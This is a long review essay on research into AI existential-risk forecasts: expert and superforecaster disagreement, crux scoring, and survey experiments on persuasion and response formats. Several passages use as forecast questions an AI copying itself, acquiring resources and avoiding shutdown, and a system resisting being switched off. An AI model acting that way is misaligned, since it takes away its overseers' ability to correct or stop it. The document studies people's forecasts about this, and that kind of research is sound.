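Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the median AI expert saw a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster saw a 0.38% chance. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000. For a less extreme AI catastrophe, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Over four months of discussion, neither group materially changed the other's forecasts.

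The two groups often agreed about the near future. Superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. That five-year difference seems too small to explain an eightfold difference in their estimates of the risk of human extinction.

Some readers and participants blamed the tournament itself. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. One participant had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another said that team discussions dwindled over the months.

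### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute answered these complaints with a smaller and more intensive study in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. They recruited 11 skeptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. For the concerned group, they recruited 11 AI safety researchers and generalists whom they expected to put the chance above 10%, starting from names suggested by Open Philanthropy staff. They chose the two groups because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between them doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

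The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarize the other's view. The skeptics also questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
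|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The study defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than Carlsmith does, as human extinction or a period of at least a million years with either fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. This definition excludes permanent rule by machines over eight billion people.

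The skeptics' arguments seem to have caused little of the concerned group's drop from 25% to 20%. Six of the group's 11 members lowered their estimates, and three of those six said the reason was how governments and the public had responded to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to pay attention. Only one of the six cited something close to an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

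Ignorance of the other side's arguments doesn't explain the result either. In a survey at the end, each group listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists mostly matched. Both groups knew that skeptics think many things would have to go wrong for extinction to happen. But a concerned participant with the alias Yael also wrote "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would have to go right to avoid extinction. This is Soares's objection to Carlsmith, and it implies that the skeptics were multiplying the probabilities of the wrong list of events. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that this point was missing from the skeptics' account of the concerned view. The survey asked for only three arguments, so the skeptics may have known about it and left it out.

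### How to score a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. For each one, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers then calculated what each person's answers implied about the likelihood of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

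A useful crux has to be reasonably likely to happen and has to matter if it does. The institute combines these in a score called the value of information, which is how much a person should expect to learn from the answer. Its published scores fit a standard formula that starts with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a probability p, entropy is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is one half. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux, the value of learning about C is the person's present entropy minus the entropy she expects to have afterward:

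H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))].

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. Her uncertainty, measured as entropy with base-10 logarithms, is 0.2173 now and would be 0.2575 after a yes or 0.1888 after a no. Weighted by the 35% and 65% chances of those answers, the average is 0.2128. The value of the question is the expected reduction in her uncertainty, which is 0.0045, or about 2%.

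A score of 2 percent is similar to the scores of the concerned group's best questions for 2030. The score is low, even though the question would move Alice by 4 to 8 percentage points, because it compares the question with learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens. There is hardly any event in the next few years that she could learn nearly as much from.

Skeptics can expect even smaller changes, whatever the reasons for their low estimates. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance would contradict herself if she also saw more than a 10% chance that some future discovery will raise her estimate above 1%, because her average future estimate would then be higher than 0.1%.

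### The question that would narrow the gap most

A question can be informative without reducing disagreement, so the institute also scored each question by how much it was expected to narrow the gap between a skeptic and a concerned participant. The highest-scoring question was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can find ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory.

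For this question, the middle pair of the 121 possible pairs was Yael and a skeptic with the alias Blake.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If METR doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The institute used a compromise probability of 22% that METR would find the abilities. With that weighting, the average future gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than today. The reduction is 5.35% on the institute's own logarithmic scale. A positive finding would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Most of the expected narrowing comes from Yael becoming less worried if METR doesn't find the abilities.

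This arithmetic shows a limit to what short-term cruxes can do. Yael's two possible estimates, weighted by the 31.5% chance Yael gives the finding, average out to the present 22.9%, so Yael doesn't expect to become less worried overall. The gap is expected to shrink only because Blake thinks the finding less likely and the compromise gives Blake's opinion some weight. If two consistent people agree on how likely an event is, neither can expect that learning whether it happens will reduce the gap between them in percentage points. Experts and superforecasters in the tournament had often agreed about the near future, so cruxes due by 2030 were never likely to settle much, although a bigger set might do better than any single one. The institute didn't ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together.

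Some questions were expected to make the disagreement worse. The concerned group's most informative question for 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change their estimates at all. One of them said that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The skeptics' most informative question was also about the views of people like themselves. It was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more by 2030.

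That could be simple deference, or it could be a sensible inference that trusted colleagues only change their minds when something important has happened. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second is more likely. Either way, these questions are poor cruxes for resolving a dispute, because they leave out what the trusted colleagues would have learned.

Making a claim precise enough to forecast could also remove what was important about it. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would all seek power and resources. But a question about whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this by 2030 scored zero for the median person in each group. One concerned participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce and so wouldn't mean much. Another complained that everything depended on who judged them.

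### Questions from interviews

If the cruxes were weak, interviewing experts more systematically might produce better ones. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then named an event that they considered at least 10% likely and that would noticeably raise their estimate. They then named events for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, assuming that the earlier events had happened. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event, or node, changes the probability of what comes after it.

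A tree looks like Carlsmith's list, but its nodes don't have to be premises. Extinction could happen without any of them, and a node can be a warning sign without being a cause. Adding nodes therefore doesn't automatically lower the estimated probability of extinction, as adding premises tends to.

The interviews produced 75 questions, which eight superforecasters rated using the same kind of score as Alice's. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

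The highest score, 6.3% of the maximum, went to a question about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response. A question about AI systems taking away people's rights, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election, scored 3.6%. The best question from the websites, about success in aligning very powerful AI, scored only 0.28%.

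The comparison is good evidence that popular questions about AI are of little use for judging extinction risk, at least to superforecasters. It is weaker evidence for the interview method, because forecasting websites choose questions people want to answer, not ones meant to detect signs of extinction risk. With eight raters, one or two responsive people can also raise an average a lot, and the raters spent at most a minute on some difficult judgments. The method was expensive, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter versions and perhaps using language models for part of the work.

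Even a question nine times as informative as a popular one may remove only a percent or two of a person's uncertainty. Experts cared more than superforecasters about whether researchers had solved alignment, and less about concrete harm. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration had split in much the same way.

### Forecasts that have come due

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, five years earlier than the experts had forecast and ten years earlier than the superforecasters had. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up that September found that both groups had badly underestimated progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to the benchmark results that occurred. That figure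 is secondhand, but the Olympiad result also suggests that both groups underestimated progress.

These misses weaken the case for deferring to superforecasters about AI. Most evidence of their skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, so it was already doubtful that this skill extends to forecasts for 2100. If they also misjudge AI over three years, anyone who trusts their 0.38% estimate needs a reason other than their record.

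But the experts were wrong too, and being closer on a mathematics contest doesn't show that they are right about extinction. Participants in the adversarial collaboration had said in advance that such results would barely change their estimates. The median skeptic gave catastrophe a 0.12% chance if AI solved new mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group gave it a slightly lower chance if AI did, 20% compared with about 24%. A skeptic whose estimate stays low after the Olympiad is therefore being consistent. A low estimate would be harder to justify after a long series of surprises in the same direction, since they would suggest that her general picture of AI is wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute has left open how far accuracy about 2030 should affect trust in forecasts for 2100.

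### Why they stayed apart

One possible explanation is that the important events come too late. The groups agreed more when the researchers asked about a wider range of harms over a thousand years. These harms included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in people's ratings of their own lives.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Skeptics |
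|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The figures are medians, so the columns don't have to add up to 100%. Both groups see a large risk, but the skeptics expect most of it after 2100. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future is 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. This is surprising because both groups see about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Some skeptics expected robots to lag behind, companies to adopt AI slowly, and a few important tasks to keep needing people.

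Timing can't explain the whole dispute, though. The concerned group's estimate is about five times the skeptics' for the wider range of harms before 2100, but more than 150 times for existential catastrophe. Much of that difference comes from the skeptics' belief that killing everyone is very hard, and knowing when powerful AI will arrive wouldn't settle whether they are right.

A crux that resolves later wouldn't necessarily reduce the disagreement either. Participants also considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group gave this a 43% chance and the skeptics 2%. Despite that gap, learning the answer was expected to increase the middle pair's disagreement by about 5%. Participants disagreed about what such growth would imply, with ten saying it would make catastrophe more likely, eight less likely, and four seeing no effect.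 Some thought it would mean that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others that powerful AI had arrived.

Different starting assumptions explain more of the disagreement. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that humans wiped out many large mammals on most continents, and expected a more intelligent species to be as dangerous to us. The two groups would interpret the same finding differently. If METR does find the dangerous abilities, the median skeptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, to 1%, but the median concerned participant would still give 25%.

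The two sides may have been imagining different findings, however. One skeptic pointed out that the answer could be "Yes, but only barely" if a model passed the test in a very weak form. Someone who already fears AI may picture a system fighting off a government that wants to switch it off. Yudkowsky's complaint about conditioning applies here to both sides. A more detailed description of the event in the question could remove part of the apparent difference in assumptions.

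The skeptics' distrust of long arguments probably matters too. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted demonstrations instead. The skeptics' tenfold response to the METR question fits that finding. But a commenter on the institute's summary asked whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on every subject or only on AI, which might be special pleading. Another commenter suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who expects things to continue as before, so the groups may not differ in how much they trust long arguments. Nobody has yet tested the same people on a different dispute.

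A third commenter took the skeptics' resistance as strong evidence against the argument. He reasoned that if smart people with good forecasting records study a long argument and barely change their minds, it is probably too weak to overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future. This would be more convincing if the superforecasters' records covered similar questions. He also assumed that they judged the argument the concerned group was making, which is somewhat doubtful because they omitted the point about survival.

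Karger and colleagues emphasize incentives. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on distant questions, where a wrong answer wouldn't soon embarrass them. They report that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run AI forecasts. The overestimates do suggest a bias, but an unbiased person who expected AI to become dangerous only later would also make extreme forecasts only about the long run. And since both findings concern people who see a high risk, they don't explain why superforecasters didn't raise their forecasts.

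Weak incentives and unanswerable questions can't be the only causes, because scientists also resist changing their minds when experiments can test their claims. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done joint research with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, such as that they now knew when each side's theory held. The AI forecasters similarly found that they disagreed less about whether AI would cause serious harm than about when it would and whether anyone would survive.

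The forecasters never estimated the risk using each other's lists of steps. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends this kind of exchange, in which one person fills in her own probabilities for another's decomposition. A skeptic could start with Soares's list of conditions for survival. If she gave each condition a high probability, she and Soares would be disagreeing about how likely those conditions are. If, like Carlsmith, she doubted that survival requires them all, they would have to settle that before comparing probabilities.

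## Survey experiments with arguments and stories about AI risk

The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on AI risk, while most people spend a few minutes reading a headline or a short explanation. Researchers have begun to test how such brief reading affects people's views. Their tests measure stated probability, concern and persuasion, but cannot show whether anyone's estimate became more accurate.

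### Short arguments, with and without objections

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four 2024 polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main round. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI, if developed, would be to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each person then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, warns that this was a "small and scrappy poll" without careful analysis or error checking.

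Ten of the texts were the short premise lists in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One of these lists closely resembles the takeover argument with four premises.

In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If those percentages cover all 500 people, about 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so even the direction of the effect is a little uncertain.

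The eleventh text was a control. It had the same introduction as the others, which led readers to expect an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the argument that followed was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants found it the third most compelling of the eleven. It ranked third from last at raising estimates, so changes in estimates distinguished it from the real arguments somewhat better than the ratings did. The two measures often diverged. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

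The differences between the real arguments are also hard to interpret, because only about 45 people in the main round would have read each text, and perhaps nine of them raised their estimates. With that caution, the arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of hand did best, including *Ten arguments*' case that AI will help more people develop dangerous technologies, and do so faster. Arguments about AI systems as hostile or indifferent agents came next.

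An appeal to expert opinion did worst, which surprised AI Impacts because people use it so often when they defend concern about AI in public. A commenter suggested that the appeal did badly because many participants would have had to lower their estimates to agree with the experts. The text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, while participants began with a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. If the commenter is right, participants trusted the experts, and the argument persuaded them to lower their estimates.

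AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* cautions that the arguments often describe the same scenario or rely on the same evidence. The effects of the ten arguments therefore shouldn't be added up to predict that someone who read them all would move by 13 points.

In the first round, each argument had a list of counterarguments underneath. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates also said they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in two later rounds, and estimates rose overall.

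A split of 21 to 7 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the counterarguments probably did lower the estimates. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the first round was tiny and the researchers compared separate rounds instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments or not. Readers also saw the objections last, with no replies. One commenter suggested adding a response to each objection, which might cancel the effect of merely learning that an objection exists and leave people with a better understanding of the argument.

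*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what people thought before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. This audience did hear replies to the argument. Nate Soares presented the case from his book with Yudkowsky for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that language models might understand human values because they learn from human data. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

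About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 left them unchanged. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

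| How much they had heard about the arguments before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing before the talk. The pattern could arise because newcomers have the most to learn from a talk. It may also arise partly because the survey asked about familiarity only afterward, when people who found the talk eye-opening may have decided that they had known little before it. The decline among experts comes from two people.

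The sample is also far from typical. People who choose to spend an evening on a book about human extinction are likely to take the subject seriously, and their starting average was twice that of AI Impacts' participants, who had answered a somewhat different question. Because there was no control group that heard another talk, some of the increase could come from social pressure, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, although people answered anonymously. Of the 129 people who filled in the first survey, 40 have no matching second one. If the unpersuaded were more likely to leave early, the average change among those who stayed is too high for the whole audience. The speaker was also one of the two people who analyzed the results.

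Chance does not plausibly explain 29 increases and 6 decreases, though. Together with the polls, the result suggests that objections lower people's estimates less when someone answers them. That comparison is weak, because an hour in a lecture hall with a persuasive author differs in many other ways from a few paragraphs on a screen.

### Vivid details

In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues tested short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. They wrote two versions of each story, one following an individual victim and the other using statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

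Concern rose after every story, and it rose 0.06 points more on the concern scale after the versions with an individual victim (p = .016). Judging by the p-value and the sample size, that difference is about a tenth of a standard deviation, so the two groups' scores would overlap almost completely. Earlier laboratory research mostly found no effect of vividness, but it could easily have missed an effect this small.

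Participants also rated the victim stories as more vivid. (One caption in the write-up has this reversed, but the statistics match the text.) Ward and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable. Vividness accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06 points, and a sense that the risk was controllable accounted for almost nothing. Their conclusion that vividness fully explains the difference is too strong, because the margin of error on the remaining 0.02 points includes both zero and the whole 0.06. Participants also rated vividness themselves, so some may have called a story vivid because it had worried them.

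The most compelling story was about a single victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was also the only hypothetical story, as the others came from news reports. This is weak evidence that stories about catastrophes that haven't happened can be compelling. But one victim is much easier to picture than the end of humanity, and the experiment measured concern, not how likely people thought the event was.

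Travis M.'s *Study Report* seems to contradict this finding. In October 2025 he gave 403 Americans a list of 16 possible problems with AI, from misinformation to superintelligence. Half saw a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the other half also saw a longer description with examples. The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant, and he concludes that the extra detail made no difference.

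The two results are compatible, because his 0.14 was probably at least as large, relative to how much people's scores varied, as the difference between the victim stories and the statistical ones. But his sample was much smaller, and an experiment with 403 people would detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation only about one time in five. The longer descriptions also mixed stories with reasoning. In the one for superintelligence, readers imagine a billion brilliant AI systems working together, then read why a system told to make as much money as possible would try to stop anyone from switching it off. A reader who became more worried could have been responding to either the picture or the reasoning.

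Stories about AI also tend to describe machines as if they think and want things. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language has an effect of its own in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either language models or the systems that recommend videos and products. One version of the text on language models said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including views on who is responsible for harm and whether people will lose control of AI. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favored no effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

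This makes it less likely that human-sounding verbs alone make a takeover story convincing. Stating a motive may still make a story more convincing, as it did in Tversky and Kahneman's story about a secretive businessman, because a motive explains what happens next. Replacing "exhibit patterns" with "behave in ways" doesn't add that kind of explanation.

Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI, to check that a single reading session could change anyone's views. Afterward these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The result for loss of control, the subject closest to the articles' warnings, was inconclusive.

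The evidence for the change in views about society is very strong: the data were about 147,000 times more likely if there was an effect than if there was none (the Bayes factor). The change in confidence about testing is less certain, because the survey asked different questions on that subject before and after, in the same order for everyone, so some of the difference may come from the questions. The researchers also looked only at changes within this group, although they could have compared it with the people who read neutral explanations.

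### Extinction and nearer harms

Some critics accept that warnings of extinction move people, and argue that the warnings therefore draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favorable results.

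Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone.

Existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential disasters by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in both experiments that used that scale. To rate capability, people judged how likely AI was to cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi suspected that people were mixing up several things in their answers, and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. The increase is therefore decent evidence that headlines change what people think AI could do, but weaker evidence that they change how probable people think a disaster is.

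Headlines about existential risk didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who saw them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other measures showed either small increases or no clear change. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

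So worrying about one AI risk doesn't seem to make individual readers worry less about others. But a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose among dangers, even if people rate all of them as serious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to public agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

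Messages about extinction do badly when people have to choose between messages about AI. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025), with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

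Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, it ranked fourth.

The researchers design campaigns, and they present the test as confirmation of a strategy they argue for in the rest of their paper. They worry about extinction, but they recommend campaigning on jobs and children, hoping that the resulting laws, such as mandatory safety tests, will also reduce the larger risks. They attribute the poor result for extinction to people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth, and difficulty relating to events outside their experience. They admit that they haven't tested any of these explanations on AI.

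With almost 16,000 answers, the ranking of the 18 messages is unlikely to be due to chance. The ranking of the themes is less certain, because each theme had only three messages and one bad message could lower the whole theme's ranking. In the mental health theme, a one-sentence story about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real did so poorly that it had this effect.

The scores are also relative. Last place means that people preferred the other messages, but the ranking doesn't show whether any of the 18 persuaded them. People were predicting what would persuade them, and nobody signed a petition or called a representative during the test. Rebecca Collins's participants had made this kind of prediction badly for colorful messages.

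The failure of the therapist message doesn't refute Ward and colleagues' findings. They compared two ways of telling people about the same danger and measured concern, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues compared different dangers and asked what would make people act. A story could easily be the best way to raise concern about a nerve agent even if an appeal about jobs is better at getting people to sign a petition. Neither study supports the common assumption that frightening people about extinction is an easy way to mobilize them.

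### Buttons, sliders and odds

Surveys that ask for a probability have another problem, because the answer depends partly on how people enter it. AI Impacts had people use a text box, a slider, or buttons labeled with ranges. Before reading any argument, people who used the buttons gave substantially lower estimates than the others. Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, suggested that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

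The response format also affected how often people changed their answers. They raised and lowered them more often with a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. They changed them about as often with buttons as with a text box, which is odd because a single button might cover 5% to 25% and should therefore hide many real changes.

The Harvard survey also used ranges, but five of its seven options began at 20% or higher, and the lowest was "under 5%". By Young's reasoning, this list could make high answers seem normal. The ranges also make the size of the changes hard to judge, because Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range for their averages. Someone who moved from 59% to 61% would count as having moved from 50% to 70%, and someone who moved from 41% to 59% would count as unchanged.

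The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest known effect of this kind. During its persuasion tournament, the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate for human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 5%, close to the experts' 6% and well above the superforecasters' 1%. In a follow-up, the institute gave members of the same sample examples of low-probability events and asked for odds instead of percentages. The median fell to about 1 in 15 million.

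The estimate therefore fell by a factor of roughly 750,000 without anyone offering an argument about extinction. Because the institute changed two things at once, the fall could be due to the examples, the odds or both. The lower estimate isn't necessarily better, since people who have just read about very rare events may assume that their answer should be similarly improbable. But it would be unwise to report the 5% estimate of extinction risk as a belief the public held before anyone asked.

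A single summary figure can mislead in other ways. When Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% and the median was about 15%. College graduates surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 2% for nearly the same event. An advocate could truthfully cite any of these figures as the typical American's estimate.

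Effects of this size make it hard to compare premise lists with stories. Someone who answers a single question in whole percentages can't give an answer between 0 and 1%. If she instead gives 1% to each of four premises, the product is 1 in 100 million. Multiplying can therefore produce a lower answer simply because it allows smaller nonzero numbers. A person who thinks the chance of a takeover is 1 in 10,000 may write 1% when asked directly, but get much closer to her real opinion by judging the steps.

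### An experiment nobody seems to have run

None of these studies presents the same AI scenario to one group as a list of premises and to another as a story, and nobody seems to have published one that does. Any answer to whether the form of an AI risk argument changes people's judgment of it therefore still relies on analogies with the experiments about Linda, Poland and cars that won't start.

The experiment wouldn't be difficult. A psychologist could rewrite the drug company story as a list of premises with the same claims, dates and length, then randomly assign people to four groups.

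| | Readers estimate each step as they go | Readers estimate only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete, with the company and its engineers | Story with a pause after each event | Story without pauses |
| Abstract, with no characters | Premises, each with a question | Premises without questions |

If low estimates appear mainly in the groups that pause, the cause is judging steps separately. If high estimates appear mainly in the groups that read about the company, the cause is vividness. A fifth group should read an irrelevant text of the same length, such as the one about AI and music, to show how much estimates change when people have learned nothing about the risk.

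Everyone, including the groups that have already judged each step, should answer the same questions at the end. They should give one probability for this scenario and another for an AI catastrophe by any route. These two answers are meant to show whether the story revealed a route people had overlooked or was only coherent. They should also say how worried they are and which step they doubt most. Premise lists may be best at helping people identify that step, even if they persuade nobody. Half of each group should give probabilities as percentages and half as odds, so that the psychologist can check whether the result depends on the format.

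If the effect is about a tenth of a standard deviation, as it was for the victim stories, the experiment would need roughly 3,100 people in the four main groups for an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing whether pausing matters more for stories than for premises would require about four times as many. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 people for their third experiment alone, so the smaller sample is realistic.

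A second experiment could add the same counterarguments to both the story and the list. The fall in estimates among AI Impacts' first 40 participants involved only premise lists, where it is clear which premise an objection disputes. An objection to the story might lower estimates less, because the story's details are easy to replace. It might also lower them more, if a reader who stops believing one event stops believing the rest.

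## The premises that speakers leave unstated

Experimenters who write their own texts can control which premises a reader sees, but in conversation people leave premises out and trust the listener to supply them. A friend who tells you to take an umbrella because the forecast predicts rain hasn't said that umbrellas are worth carrying in the rain. Logicians call an argument with unstated premises an enthymeme. Feng and Hunter (2026) use the umbrella example in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* and note that most real arguments are enthymemes.

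The missing premise about umbrellas is harmless, but in a dispute about AI the missing premise may be what people disagree about. The investor Marc Andreessen argued on Lex Fridman's podcast that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and that warnings of human extinction lack it. He seems not to have stated the premise that these warnings are extraordinary claims. Yudkowsky, another guest on the podcast, would probably deny that premise, because he thinks building the AI systems in question normally leads to disaster.

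*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to look for such premises in 491 episodes of the podcast from April 2018 to March 2026.

### Rebuilding arguments from interviews

Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and effects on society. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the summaries with the transcript and wrote a final version. The three models then used the same process to extract each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. Where an argument had a gap, they added the premise that would fill it, on the assumption that the speaker meant to be coherent.

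The models sorted the premises into five types:

- definitional, about what a term covers (a claim that nobody can test is not science);
- factual, about what is or was the case (companies train AI on computers connected to the internet);
- forecast, about what will happen (superintelligence will arrive gradually);
- causal, about what produces or prevents what (good AI systems can stop rogue ones);
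- evaluative, about what is good or bad (destroying the foundations of society would be terrible).

Three operators connect the premises. Combination (+) joins premises that work together, implication (⇒) links them to what follows, and valuation (^) attaches a judgment of good or bad. One of Yann LeCun's arguments has the form (A + B) + (C + D) ⇒ conclusion. Premise A is that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate them, and B is that these assistants will block the manipulation, like a spam filter. C is that breakthroughs have always led to countermeasures, and D is that AI breakthroughs will spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He concludes that people can manage the catastrophic risks.

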